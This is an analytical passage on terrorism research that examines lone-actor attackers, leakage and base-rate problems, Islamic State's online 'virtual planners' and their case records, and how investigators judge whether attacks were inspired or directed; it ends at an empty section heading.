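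That fairly describes what Khomeini did. But the blogger applied it both to bin Laden's videos and to conservative American television hosts, who had not called for anyone's death. The Arizona gunman was also a bad example. He had schizophrenia, and investigators never established that political broadcasts had influenced him.

Critics object that the term "stochastic terrorism" blurs the difference between incitement and heated speech. They have a point, because the expected number of attackers is Np, the audience size times the chance that any one listener acts. With a large enough audience, that number can be substantial for almost any angry remark, so a popular speaker could count as a terrorist for a remark that would be harmless from an obscure one. American law uses a different test. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker means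 to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A fatwa that someone obeys 33 years later fits that test badly, though few people would call it mere heated speech.

The term is easier to defend when its users consider what the speaker urged and knew, as well as how many people heard him. Khomeini explicitly called for a killing. Paty's accusers did not, and the main dispute at their trial was whether they had foreseen one. The anti-abortion activists' later posters did not call for violence either, but the activists printed them knowing that doctors on the earlier posters had been killed.

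## How alone are lone attackers?

Most lone attackers carry out their attacks alone, but the majority had already met other extremists, and most had told somebody what they believed. A broadcaster needs only an audience if his public calls to violence can persuade isolated strangers to attack. If they can persuade only people with extremist friends, his reach also depends on those friends, whom he may never have met.

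The phrase "lone wolf" blurs the difference between attacking alone, planning alone and becoming radical alone, because it implies all three. American right-wing extremists coined the term. Many researchers now prefer "lone actor", partly because "wolf" suggests a cunning that few of these attackers have.

A person can carry out an attack alone and still have belonged to a group or had help preparing. Mohammed Bouyeri murdered the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh by himself in 2004, but he had been a central figure in a jihadist group. Timothy McVeigh counts as a lone actor in some studies even though Terry Nichols helped him prepare. *A dimensional approach to analyzing lone offender terrorism* (Borum, Fein and Vossekuil, 2012) suggests dropping the yes-or-no label and rating each case by degree on separate dimensions, including how alone the attacker was and how far anyone else directed him.

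### Whom lone actors knew

In an influential 2014 study, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. According to a summary by The Forensic Panel, an American forensic practice, 37% of them lived alone at the time and 53% seemed socially isolated. So about half did not seem isolated, and those who did may still have known some extremists.

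In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) examined 55 cases from Europe and North America, most from before 2011. They coded 198 variables for each person, mainly from press reports, biographies and court documents, with police files for five Dutch cases. Three-quarters had carried out an attack, and police had arrested the rest at an advanced stage of preparation.

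| Stage | What the researchers looked for | Share of the 55 | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming radical | Contact with radicals, extremists or terrorists | 62% | 9% |
| | Socialising with leaders or authority figures among them | 33% | 16% |
| | Recognised membership of, or participation in, such a group at some point | 31% | 4% |
| | Exposure to outside encouragement or justification of violence, including propaganda | 78% | 9% |
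| Planning and preparing | Help with planning | 16% | 11% |
| | Help with preparation | 29% | 7% |
| Deciding | Outside pressure or guidance to attack | 2 people | Not given |

The claim that lone attackers became radical alone has the least support. Most of them planned their attacks alone, though a large minority did not, and the decision to attack was nearly always their own.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. Schuurman and colleagues took 43 of their cases from the 119 in the earlier study, choosing those with the richest information about planning, and added 12 more. This choice may have inflated the figures, since comrades can testify and people who have them probably leave fuller records than recluses do. But press reports miss many friendships, which would push the figures down. One researcher also did all the coding, so nobody measured whether a second would have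 agreed with him.

The definition of a lone actor also matters. Spaaij and Hamm (2015), in *Key Issues and Research Agendas in Lone Wolf Terrorism*, had already criticised the field's definitions and inferences. Schuurman and his co-authors, for example, cite Mohammed Merah, who murdered soldiers and Jewish schoolchildren in France in 2012, as a lone actor who had help, while Hegghammer and Nesser use him to illustrate plots in which an organisation trained and encouraged the attacker. A sample of lone actors is therefore not a sample of inspired attackers, although people often treat it as one.

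### Is the category worth keeping?

In *End of the Lone Wolf* (2017), Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues argue that researchers should reconsider the "lone wolf" category and perhaps abandon it. They had collected 125 cases from 1978 to 2015 in Western Europe and North America, which they believe is nearly all of them. But the percentages they quote match those from the earlier set of 55 cases, so the essay doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings.

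They think attackers usually end up alone because of what happened between them and other people, not because of a fixed trait. Some had poor social skills, some despised their comrades as half-hearted, and some lost their companions when their circumstances changed. Brunon Kwiecien, whom Polish police arrested in 2012 on suspicion of planning to attack parliament, seems to have gone on alone only after failing to recruit anyone. David Copeland, the London nail bomber, may have done the same. Many of these men had wanted company and couldn't get it, unlike the volunteers Beam had imagined, who would choose isolation to defeat informers.

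Mullins had defended the term "lone actor" eight months before the essay appeared. He accepted that such people are seldom isolated, but argued that contact with extremists does not mean being controlled by them. Yassin Salhi, who murdered his employer near Lyon in 2015, had mixed with French extremists for years and was in touch with a friend in Syria, yet he appears to have planned the killing himself. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had once investigated Khalid Masood's links to extremists, but the authorities still concluded that he acted "wholly alone" when he killed five people at Westminster in March 2017. Mullins also worried that analysts who treat every acquaintance as evidence of a chain of command make Islamic State look more powerful than it is.

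The two sides disagree more about the purpose of the label than about the facts. A detective wants to know whom the attacker talked to, since any of those people might have reported him, while someone sorting inspired attacks from directed ones needs to know whether anybody gave orders. Mullins has the better test for sorting attacks, and the 55 cases support him, since only two of the attackers were under outside pressure or guidance.

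### Jihadists and local networks

Vidino and Marone (2022), in *Jihadist Attacks in the West*, provide the best figures on jihadists specifically. They identified 118 completed attacks by 141 attackers in North America and Europe between June 2014 and September 2022. Of the attackers, 62 (44%) had a known tie to an in-person local network, such as a group of militants or a radical preacher near where they lived or struck. Thirty-six had a known operational connection to an organisation like Islamic State, meaning they belonged to it or communicated regularly with a member. So at least 26 attackers had a known local tie but no known operational connection to such an organisation.

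The 44% with local ties is a share of all 141 attackers, including those who attacked in teams, so it does not measure local ties among lone actors. Including teams affects the figure most in 2015, the year of the Paris attacks, when 72% of 25 attackers had local ties. Without that year, the share falls to about 38% (44 of 116). The share was 54% in 2016, so it must have been below 38% in the remaining years combined.

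Foiled plots may explain part of the apparent decline in the importance of local networks. Vidino and Marone counted only attacks that took place, and they note that police are much better at stopping plots that involve several people. In the two and a half years before their count ended, European authorities foiled several complex plots, and lone actors carried out every attack that succeeded.

The other 79 attackers may not have been isolated either. The study's data came mostly from open sources, which miss some ties, and excluded by design any networks that existed only online.

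### Teenagers and online company

A teenager who spends every evening in an extremist chat group has company, even when physically alone. Binder, Kenyon and Baker Beall (2021), in *Lone Actor Terrorism*, describe the internet as a possible substitute network for lone actors, who generally lack face-to-face contacts. They found some indication that lone actors are more likely than members of groups to learn online. Gill, in *Lone-actor terrorism*, goes further and calls "online radicalisation" a misnomer. The phrase suggests that the internet alone radicalised someone, when friends, a family crisis or a preacher may also have played a part.

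Very young attackers were rare until recently. Only six of the 141 attackers in Vidino and Marone's count were under 18, all of them in Europe in 2016 and 2017, and the average age was almost 28. Australian cases since then have involved younger suspects. In April 2024 police charged a 16-year-old with terrorism over the stabbing of an Assyrian bishop in Sydney, and soon afterwards they alleged that several other Sydney teenagers had planned violence against Jewish and Assyrian people. If the allegation is right, the second case was a group plot, not the work of a lone attacker. Counts of completed attacks leave out such plots, so they may understate how many teenagers are involved.

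Writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the American military academy, Andrew Zammit and Levi West draw on two 2025 studies, Moustafa Ayad's of teenage Islamic State supporters and Nicolas Stockhammer's of lone attackers in Europe. Zammit and West attribute the rise in European attacks after October 2023 to several causes, including the group's online ecosystem, more propaganda, the reach of its Khorasan branch and its use of the war in Gaza. These all changed at about the same time, so the rise in attacks can't show how much the internet alone contributed. To separate their effects, researchers would have to know what each suspect saw, when he saw it and who was talking to him at the time.

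### Leakage

Researchers call it leakage when attackers reveal their beliefs or plans to other people, deliberately or not. They may boast to a friend, post a threat, or show colleagues execution videos.

In the 2014 study of 119 lone actors, other people knew of the attacker's extremist ideology in 79% of cases. Family or friends knew that he intended to engage in terrorism in 64%, and somebody knew details of his research, planning or preparation in 58%. Schuurman and colleagues found that 86% of their 55 lone actors had revealed their convictions, and 58% had made others think they were doing something suspicious and potentially violent. A third had said they wanted to commit an attack but gave no specifics, and 26% had disclosed a specific intention, such as killing a particular person.

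RUSI (2016), a London defence institute, found a much lower figure for lone actors, 46%, even though it counted extreme views as well as plans. Differences in the records probably explain much of the gap. Schuurman's group chose well-documented cases, and a remark to a brother-in-law enters the data only if somebody later reports it. The true rate could be near the higher figures, or the attackers in well-documented cases could have talked more than most.

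In RUSI's data, 45% of the leakage by religiously inspired attackers was to friends or family, compared with 18% for right-wing attackers. Among the 55, attackers expressed specific intentions offline in 71% of the cases, so someone reading only their posts would have missed much of what they said.

Some of these people were careless and some wanted to be famous. Others wanted approval, which lone actors often seek from people they regard as authorities before they act. Schuurman and his colleagues tried to reconstruct the usual order of events, though they had exact dates for only some of them. On average, the person first mixed with radicals, then began to talk, and only later prepared. The talk often started months or years before the attack, which seems to give the police plenty of time to act.

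### Why leakage does not predict attacks

A high rate of leakage among attackers doesn't show that someone who leaks is likely to attack, because so many other people say similar things. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and five of them will become lone attackers in the next few years. If 86% of those five and 1% of everyone else voice extremist views, about 100,000 people voice such views, and about one in 23,000 of them is a future attacker.

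The police still learn a lot from knowing that someone holds these views, because such a person is 86 times more likely to attack than the average adult. But they can't watch 23,000 people to find one attacker.

Specific threats narrow the field. If 26% of the attackers disclose a specific intention, and one in 10,000 of the other adults says something equally specific without meaning it, about one such person in 770 goes on to attack. The police would obviously want to look into a threat like that. Even so, they would be wrong nearly every time if they assumed that the speaker would carry it out. (Every figure in this example except the 86% and the 26% is invented, and nobody has good figures for the others.)

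The studies can't supply those figures because they start from known attackers and look back. After a murder, detectives and reporters question everyone the killer knew, and his old remarks take on a new meaning. Nobody interviews the neighbours of a man who ranted for a year but never attacked anyone. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) found that the man who carried out the deadliest attack on Jews in American history had shown 72% of the signs on an 18-item list of warnings. That is useful to an investigator who already has a suspect. To find out how well the list distinguishes attackers from other people, researchers would have to count those who score just as high and hurt no one.

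To help fill this gap, *The Base Rate Study* compares lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the general public. The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder, low self-control or no job, and less likely to have children or to have been to university. These differences are real but of little use for predicting who will attack, because millions of people are unemployed or have a criminal record and very few of them become terrorists.

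Correctly suspecting someone may not be enough to prevent an attack. The authorities already suspected 27% of the 55 of involvement in terrorism during planning or preparation. Mullins points out that such people are often unpredictable, so investigators find too little to act on and have to drop the surveillance months or years before the attack.

### The Bondi gunmen and the el Matari network

Naveed Akram, the surviving suspect in the Bondi Beach attack, had come to the attention of the intelligence agency ASIO six years earlier. In 2019 he knew at least two Islamic State supporters through a street preaching group and a prayer centre in Sydney, according to CTC Sentinel.

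Isaac el Matari spent months in custody in Lebanon for trying to join Islamic State. Back in Sydney, he called himself the group's commander in Australia and planned an insurgency of about 1,000 people. The judge who later sentenced him called the plan "grandiose". Youseff Uweinat encouraged young people to support Islamic State. Courts convicted both men of belonging to the group. The two men's circle had contacts in Syria, Kenya and the United States, and was involved in the only two jihadist plots known in New South Wales between October 2017 and March 2024.

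ASIO investigated Akram for six months from October 2019 and later said that he "did not adhere to or intend to engage in violent extremism at that time". Nobody disputes that he knew the two men, but how close he was to them is disputed. ASIO and the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, argued about it publicly in February 2026 over a television documentary. It is unclear whether he or his father had anything to do with the network after 2019.

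Under Vidino and Marone's definition, Naveed Akram would correctly count as tied to a local network, but that classification would reveal little about the network's part in his attack. The network may have given him convictions that he kept quietly for six years. ASIO may have judged him correctly in 2020, and something else may have changed him afterwards. Or his contact with the network may have continued unnoticed. The database entry would be the same in each case, and the 62 attackers in the actual count presumably include some equally uncertain cases.

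The argument over the network may also distract from closer ties. The two gunmen acted together, so neither was a lone actor. In the six months before the attack, Sajid Akram separated from his wife and both men moved out of the family home. Naveed also left his job as a bricklayer at some point in 2025. Police have been looking into whether Naveed's mother had "kept them in check". If she had, the important change in 2025 was the loss of her restraint. Researchers who study lone actors' social ties have paid much less attention to people who restrained the attacker than to those who encouraged him.

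### Someone who really was alone

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 over 17 years. He lived by himself in a cabin in Montana, had no accomplices and belonged to no movement. Schuurman and colleagues treat him and Anders Breivik as exceptions, and object to presenting them as typical lone actors. Kaczynski's case shows that a person can become violent, plan and attack without a circle of extremists around them.

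Even Kaczynski revealed enough in his writing to be identified. In 1995 newspapers printed his long essay against industrial society, and his brother recognised ideas and turns of phrase from family letters. The FBI arrested him the following spring.

He is also a poor example of what a broadcast can do, because he was not responding to anyone's call. Roshonara Choudhry is a better example. She knew al-Awlaki only from his online lectures and had no known extremist friends. Her case suggests that a broadcast alone can sometimes move someone to attack.

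### Does a broadcast reach strangers?

The 55 cases suggest that broadcasts work far better on people who already know extremists. Of the attackers, 62% had radical contacts, 29% apparently had none, and 9% were unknown. People with such contacts are a small part of any large audience. If they make up one listener in 100, a listener with radical contacts is about 200 times as likely to attack as one without, and if they make up one in ten, about 19 times as likely. So p, the chance that a given listener acts, varies enormously within one audience and is very close to zero for most of the people a broadcaster reaches.

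People inclined to violence go looking for others like themselves, as Kwiecien and Copeland apparently did, so the contacts may not have caused the difference. Involvement with radicals tended to come before the talk of violence, which is slight evidence of a real effect. Friends who approve of killing could plausibly weaken a person's ordinary reluctance to kill, while a speech from a distant spokesman may not be enough to do so. But nobody has compared isolated and connected people who heard the same message and started out with the same views.

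Even on these figures, nearly three attackers in ten had no known radical contacts, so a movement with a very large audience could expect an occasional volunteer from among people without such contacts. It would get more volunteers from a smaller audience whose members already encouraged each other. Islamic State had both kinds of audience in 2015, when its propaganda was widespread and 18 of the 25 jihadists who attacked in the West had ties to a local network.

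## What did Islamic State's virtual planners add?

Islamic State's virtual planners gave volunteers in other countries encouragement, suggestions and somebody to report to, but most of the plots they guided failed. Most lone attackers had already found the company of other extremists. A planner could provide some of that company to a sympathiser who had no extremist friends nearby, but their contact also gave the police another way to discover the plot.

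The planners worked mostly from Syria between 2014 and 2017. They sought out volunteers online or responded to those who contacted them. They persuaded people who wanted to join Islamic State abroad to attack at home instead, helped them choose a target and kept them committed through weeks of messages. They also asked for a video that the group could publish afterwards.

According to Dass, the planners reportedly belonged to a foreign operations division under al-Adnani, the spokesman who had broadcast the 2014 call for attacks. He mainly approved operations, while regional teams recruited people who spoke their languages. Al-Adnani could therefore reach a sympathiser in the West through a public speech or through a private conversation with one of his men. It is unclear how closely he or other leaders supervised those conversations.

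### Junaid Hussain and Munir Abdulkader

Junaid Hussain was a British hacker who left for Syria in 2013 while on bail. He became the best known of about a dozen English-speaking operatives in Raqqa, Islamic State's Syrian capital.

Munir Abdulkader, a 21-year-old from Ohio, opened Twitter accounts in July 2014 to support Islamic State and later contacted Hussain. He wanted to go to Syria. In the spring of 2015 the two decided that going to an airport had become too dangerous, and a prosecutor said Hussain "helped push him to a different course". Hussain told him to kidnap a soldier and film the killing, and gave him a soldier's name and address. He then suggested attacking a police station in Cincinnati. When Abdulkader wrote that he had enjoyed his first visit to a shooting range, Hussain replied that next time Abdulkader would be shooting unbelievers.

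Abdulkader's supposed accomplice was an FBI informant, who had also discussed the plan with Hussain. Agents watched Abdulkader at the shooting range and arrested him after he bought a rifle in a sting. He pleaded guilty. An American air strike killed Hussain that August.

Hussain had chosen the victim and planned the attack, so he did far more than a broadcaster could. But Abdulkader might have turned to violence at home without him. *Foreign Terrorist Fighters*, a 2025 survey of people who travel to fight for such groups, attributes about 10% of "inspired" attacks since July 2014 to people who had tried and failed to reach a war zone. According to the American government, a Minneapolis man tried twice in December 2024 to reach Somalia to join Islamic State, and then apparently began considering an attack in the United States. The survey uses "inspired" loosely, so planners may have encouraged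 some of these people, but a failed journey may be enough to turn someone towards an attack at home.

Hussain could also answer questions, which nobody can do in a recorded speech. Munther Omar Saleh, a New Yorker, asked him whether a friend's planned attack on the police was religiously permissible if the friend meant to die in it. Hussain said it was, if the friend had no other way to fight them. The friend, Fareed Mumuni, later stabbed an FBI agent who had come to search his home, but body armour saved the agent.

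Others turned Hussain down. A Minnesota man refused when Hussain and a colleague asked him to carry out an attack, and a court later convicted him of lying about the contact. In North Carolina, Justin Sullivan told Hussain that he was about to attack, and Hussain asked for a video first. Sullivan refused because he was saving the filming for something bigger. An undercover FBI employee had also been in touch with Sullivan, and agents arrested him before he could attack.

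### Two recruits of Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani

Emanuel Lutchman, 25, of Rochester, New York, found contact details for the planner Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani in an Islamic State document online. They began writing to each other in December 2015. Lutchman wanted to join the group in Libya, but al-Sudani told him he must first prove himself with an attack in the United States, and promised to vouch for him when he reached Libya. Al-Sudani proposed New Year's Eve, when there would be crowds, and asked for a video in which Lutchman pledged allegiance to the group.

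All three of Lutchman's accomplices were working for the FBI. They gave him the $40 he needed for supplies because he had no money. He had spent most of the previous ten years in prison, was mentally ill and had tried several times to kill himself. He picked a local restaurant and bar as his target. Its owner had repeatedly chased him away for begging, so he may have had a personal reason for choosing it. Agents arrested him on 30 December, immediately after he recorded the video, and he later pleaded guilty.

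The other American whom al-Sudani is known to have recruited for a domestic plot was Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, a former member of the Virginia National Guard. Jalloh had gone to West Africa in 2015 hoping to join Islamic State in Libya, but he changed his mind and met al-Sudani online on his way home. A relative in Sierra Leone gave $700 to al-Sudani's contact there, so in this case the volunteer's side paid the planner. Al-Sudani then introduced Jalloh to a supposed supporter in the United States who was an FBI informant. Agents arrested Jalloh in July 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

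He left prison early, in December 2024. In March 2026 he opened fire on a class of army officer cadets at Old Dominion University in Virginia, where he was a student, killing their instructor and injuring two students. The cadets stabbed and disarmed him, and he died. The university had not known about his conviction, according to *Virginia university didn't know of student's conviction before campus shooting, report says* (Rankin, 2026).

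An American strike had killed al-Sudani almost ten years earlier. In 2016 Jalloh had told the informant that he kept thinking about an attack like Nidal Hasan's at the Fort Hood army base. Hasan's example therefore seems to have mattered more to him than al-Sudani's advice. Unless somebody else had taken al-Sudani's place, Jalloh went on wanting to kill soldiers without a planner to encourage him.

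### Rachid Kassim in France

Planners had more success in France. Researchers have linked Rachid Kassim, who ran a Telegram channel, to the murder of a police couple in Magnanville in June 2016. The killer was suspected of acting under a planner's influence. Researchers have also linked Kassim to two teenagers who killed an 85-year-old priest in Saint-Étienne-du-Rouvray, Normandy, the following month. People at first thought volunteers had carried out both attacks without help from Islamic State.

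Officials think Kassim was also behind more than half of the 17 plots that the French authorities foiled in 2016. If so, the police stopped at least nine of his plots, while two attacks linked to him ended in murder. A planner who can message many people at once may accept that failure rate, because he spends little except time on each volunteer and isn't the one who goes to prison. Kassim was still in danger, though, and an American-led air strike in Iraq targeted him in February 2017.

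### How many plots had a planner?

In *Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots*, Zammit compared the available counts. He calls a plot virtually planned if Islamic State operatives encouraged, instructed or advised the attackers through sustained online communication, and the attackers had no physical connection to the group, such as having trained with it.

| Region | Period | Virtually planned | All Islamic State plots | Share |
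|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | January 2014 to October 2016 | 16 | 38 | 42% |
| United States | March 2014 to March 2017 | 8 | 38 | 21% |
| Australia | January 2014 to December 2017 | 5 | About 19 | About 26% |

The European figure comes from *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016), which found online instruction in 19 plots. Zammit removed three that involved fighters who had returned from abroad, and in some of the rest the evidence of instruction was only suggestive. Nesser and colleagues agreed that more attackers were getting instructions online than before, but thought it too early to speak of a new paradigm in recruitment.

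Zammit initially counted six Australian plots. He dropped one after a court revealed that the two supposed extremists abroad communicating with the attacker were undercover police officers.

A single exchange of messages with Islamic State operatives shows contact, but doesn't by itself show that they guided an attack. After Anis Amri attacked a Christmas market in Berlin in December 2016, Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and Madeleine Blackman wrote in War on the Rocks that the case had many of the hallmarks of virtual planning, though they acknowledged that much about it was still unknown. Investigators had established that Amri communicated with Islamic State operatives over Telegram at least once.

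Worldwide totals vary even more. According to Zammit, *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (Cragin and Weil, 2018) counted 51 virtually planned plots between 2014 and 2017 in countries where Islamic State had no province, 17 of them in the West. Zammit thinks 17 is too low, and the three counts in the table add up to 29. Dass counted 57 virtually directed plots worldwide from 2014 to 2020.

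*Addressing the Threat of Homegrown Violent Extremists Sympathetic to the Islamic State* (Cragin 2019) gives the broadest estimate. It covers 455 attacks and foiled plots outside the group's territory over five years. People who had never gone abroad to fight carried out or planned 80% of them, but only 36% of the 455 were truly inspired, with no known tie to Islamic State's recruitment networks. By subtraction, about 200 plots involved people who had stayed at home and had some tie to those networks. That is several times Dass's count of 57, mainly because a tie to a recruiter is much easier to find than guidance from a planner. Cragin's count could include a man who talked to a recruiter in a chatroom and then plotted alone, while Dass's would exclude him.

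### Why most of the plots failed

Dass found that 89% of the 57 plots he studied failed. About six succeeded, most of them using simple methods. Virtually planned attacks also seem to have done worse than other kinds. Cragin and Weil found that in Europe and the United States they were less successful than attacks by fighters who had returned from abroad. Cragin reports that the authorities stopped 69% of attacks that Islamic State plotters orchestrated from overseas, compared with 58% of those by people who had stayed at home.

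Strangers online cannot easily check who they are talking to, so a volunteer may be taking orders from someone with no authority in Islamic State. *The Role of Virtual Planners in the 2015 Anzac Day Terror Plot* (2017) describes a Melbourne man who received online instructions on choosing targets, preparing, staying committed and getting publicity. One of the people instructing him was a juvenile in Britain.

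The planner has the same difficulty. In five of seven American plots from 2015 and 2016 that involved planners, an FBI informant or undercover agent had also gained the volunteer's trust. An agent has a great advantage over a planner in Raqqa because he can meet the volunteer in person, drive them to a shop and learn the local area.

A would-be attacker's risk of being caught grows with every accomplice he takes on. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the people who offer to help him online are working for the police. If he accepts three of them, the chance that all three are genuine is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, so he will probably be caught. In Lutchman's case, all three accomplices were informants.

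A planner also has trouble judging how capable a volunteer is. Islamic State planners spent at least 17 months trying to get a small group in India to carry out an attack. They eventually had two rusty pistols delivered, with ammunition that didn't work. The police had been listening to the group's calls, and the members told the police everything they knew once they were arrested.

The failure rate may still exaggerate how badly the planners did, because their successes are harder to recognise than their failures. Police can question an arrested volunteer and search his phone, but if an attacker dies and nobody can read his messages, researchers may count the attack as inspired. In May 2015 two gunmen attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas, and died before they could get inside. One of them had exchanged 109 encrypted messages that day with someone overseas, reportedly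 Hussain, and the FBI could not read them. Hussain told Abdulkader that he had been involved in directing the attack, but he had reason to exaggerate his role.

The figures also don't prove that a planner makes a plot worse, because people who seek help from a stranger may be less competent than those who feel able to act alone. Researchers could measure what the planners added only by comparing volunteers of similar ability with and without planners, and nobody has good information on volunteers' ability.

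### The Sydney plane plot

The 2017 plot to blow up an airliner from Sydney went further than most because the volunteers had family in Islamic State and the group sent them bomb parts.

Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat had moved to Sydney from Lebanon. Their brother Tarek was fighting for Islamic State in Raqqa, and in January 2017 he asked them to contact him. Tarek worked with a man whom the Australian courts called only "the Controller". Denmark's public broadcaster identified him as Basil Hassan, a Danish engineer suspected of trying to murder a writer in Copenhagen. An operative in Turkey posted a partly built bomb to Australia, and Hassan sent Khaled messages guiding him through the rest of the work.

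On 15 July the brothers took the bomb to the airport. They planned to get it aboard a flight carrying 400 passengers by hiding it in the hand luggage of another brother, Amer, who knew nothing about it. A check-in agent told Amer that his bags were too heavy. Khaled feared that somebody would discover the bomb, so he took it out and let Amer fly without it. He then lied to Hassan about why the plan had failed. The judge later concluded that Khaled had done both to protect himself.

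Australian authorities did not know about the plot until a foreign intelligence service warned them on 26 July, more than six months after it began. Police arrested the brothers three days later. The court sentenced Khaled to 40 years in prison and Mahmoud to 36.

Family ties gave both sides a trust that Hussain and al-Sudani rarely had with their recruits. Tarek knew that his brothers were sincere, and they knew he really belonged to Islamic State. Sending parts also spared the brothers much of the work they had no skill for. The brothers failed when the planners asked them to make other weapons themselves, including a chemical one. Airport security would probably have detected the main bomb, since it detected a replica in every police test.

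It is debatable whether this was an enabled attack or a directed one. Islamic State proposed it, supplied the weapon and supervised the work, but had not trained the brothers or sent anyone to join them. Zammit includes it among his five virtually planned Australian plots. The six types of link described earlier don't settle the question, because "remote contact with directives" covers both someone who receives bomb parts and someone who receives only a message telling him to attack. Few planners could have copied the method, because few had relatives who were committed to the cause and living undetected in the target country.

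### After the air strikes

Dass reports that virtually planned plots fell steeply after 2016, and links the fall to the deaths of key planners, mostly between 2015 and 2017, and to Islamic State's loss of most of its territory by around 2018. According to Cragin, 21 virtual planners were killed on the battlefield.

In the English-speaking countries, the planners' deaths fit the timing better than the loss of Raqqa does. American plots involving planners fell from six in 2015 to one in 2016, and Islamic State did not lose Raqqa until October 2017. Four of Australia's five virtually planned plots came between September 2014 and May 2015. Hussain, who guided the last of those four, died in August 2015, and only the plane plot came later. Sympathisers in Australia kept attacking during those years, so the fall in virtually planned plots there was not simply part of a general decline. The numbers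 are small, but they suggest that a few fluent English speakers with a large following were hard to replace.

Losing territory probably also reduced the planners' prestige, because they could no longer say they were writing from the caliphate. Dass thinks that the group's fading image made it less attractive to recruits, and that military pressure left it less time for such plots. In 2018 Zammit doubted that the loss of territory would make much difference, though he hoped to be proved wrong, because people in Somalia, Libya and Britain had also guided or encouraged plotters. The fall in plots suggests that he was partly wrong, but planners did find other places to work from.

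### Islamic State Khorasan

The most important of those places was Afghanistan, home of Islamic State Khorasan. Dass cites a count of at least 15 foreign plots by the group, nine of them very advanced. Many involved Central Asians, particularly Tajiks. In April 2020 German police arrested four Tajiks who had received instructions over Telegram for attacks on American and NATO bases. The man instructing them had earlier helped guide the 2017 Stockholm attacker. In December 2023 Kyrgyz authorities discovered a plot by two 16-year-olds to attack a church and a city square, and found messages from recruiters on their phones.

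The branch's deadliest operations do not show that messages alone were enough to produce an attack. One of the suicide bombers who attacked Kerman, in Iran, in January 2024 had reportedly made contact with Islamic State through Telegram, but he then trained in a camp in Afghanistan. The bombing was therefore a directed attack with online recruitment.

In March 2024 four Tajik gunmen killed more than 130 people at a concert hall near Moscow. One of them said in an interrogation video that a preacher had approached him on Telegram and offered him money. A prisoner's statement to his interrogators is weak evidence, but other reports also describe online handlers, including a man called Sayfullo who allegedly directed the attack. If the attack depended mainly on these handlers, it was by far the most successful remotely guided attack on record. But the gunmen also had suspected links to a network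 in Dagestan, in southern Russia, where security forces found weapons and explosives, and wider links in Turkey and Tajikistan. Dass thinks these existing networks probably contributed a great deal. The offer of payment, if genuine, also suggests that at least one gunman acted partly for money, unlike Abdulkader or Lutchman.

American intelligence had warned both Iran and Russia of possible attacks. It is not publicly known whether the warnings came from online messages or from other sources.

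Hussain and Kassim were public figures with their own followers, but according to Dass, the men behind newer plots often appear only under a first name. Many of them seem to be sympathisers who encourage each other without formally planning anything.

*Foreign Terrorist Fighters* finds that foreign members of Islamic State still guide and pay for sympathisers' attacks from a distance. In 2025 Pakistan arrested Özgür Altun, the most senior Turkish member of the group in Afghanistan, after a tip from Turkish intelligence. He had raised money, produced propaganda and helped people travel into and out of Europe, including for attacks. Soon after his arrest, Islamic State supporters online noted his absence and gave out a new address for donations.

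## How is an attack judged inspired or directed, and what is a claim worth?

Investigators judge whether an attack was inspired or directed by looking for earlier contact between the attacker and an organisation. They often find that contact only months later, or learn that the person at the other end was an impostor. A group's public claim that it or its supporters carried out an attack is weak evidence by itself. Islamic State has claimed attacks it had no known connection to and has not claimed others that its planners had guided.

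### What investigators have to work with

Messages on phones and computers are usually the best evidence, because they can show who suggested what, and when. Sid Ahmed Ghlam, a student who planned to attack a church near Paris in April 2015, had a laptop in his car with instructions from two handlers, according to The New York Times' *Not 'lone wolves' after all* (2017). Police cannot always get such messages so easily. In the Indian plot with the rusty pistols, an investigator said that officials worked out the full extent of the case only because the suspects confessed and gave up their passwords. Even then, the suspects could not say what country their contacts came from. The suspects' families deny the plot and accuse the authorities of planting evidence.

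Travel may point to training, but investigators can miss its significance. An official inquiry described the four men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005 as autonomous. A year after the attack, al-Qaeda released a video in which its deputy leader said that two of the bombers had visited one of its camps in Pakistan. *The Myth of Lone-Wolf Terrorism* (Gartenstein-Ross and Barr, 2016) reports that Western intelligence agencies have since corroborated his claim.

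Payments show that people are connected, but not always why. Bahrun Naim, an Indonesian planner in Raqqa, wired money home, at first to help families travel to Syria and only later to pay for attacks. An investigator who saw only the bank records could not have told which transfers were for travel and which were for attacks.

Pledges of allegiance are even easier to misread, since anyone can make one alone. Vidino and Marone found that 65 of the 141 attackers they studied had pledged allegiance to a jihadist organisation, almost always Islamic State, but only 36 of the 141 had a known operational connection to one. So at least 29 attackers had pledged allegiance without any known operational connection.

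Witnesses can describe an attacker's moods and opinions but seldom know about his private messages. After a lorry driver killed 86 people in Nice in July 2016, a former employer told investigators that the man used to have "a strange look in his eyes". That may bear on why he did it, but it doesn't show whether he had a handler.

### Links that came to light later

Gartenstein-Ross and Barr complain that commentators usually call an attacker a lone wolf within 24 hours, before investigators can find much. Ghlam shot himself in the leg before he reached the church he planned to attack. In August 2015 Ayoub El-Khazzani tried to open fire on a train to Paris, but his gun jammed and passengers overpowered him. The two looked like unconnected amateurs. After the Paris attacks that November, it emerged that Abdelhamid Abaaoud, the ground commander, had directed both men. Officials had missed his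 network partly because they had treated its failed attacks as separate cases.

The same thing happened with Rachid Kassim's French recruits the following summer. The murders in Magnanville and Normandy and a failed car bombing near Notre-Dame cathedral at first looked like separate events. By September, officials said Kassim linked at least four plots since June, according to iNFOnews' *Officials*, an Associated Press report. The two Normandy attackers had not known each other until he introduced them. One of the women arrested over the car bomb had been engaged to the Magnanville killer and then to one of the Normandy attackers, a connection an investigator could notice only by comparing the three case files.

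Gartenstein-Ross and Barr suspect that officials sometimes prefer the lone-wolf label because the public expects the police to stop a network but accepts that one man acting alone is hard to spot.

### Links that fell apart

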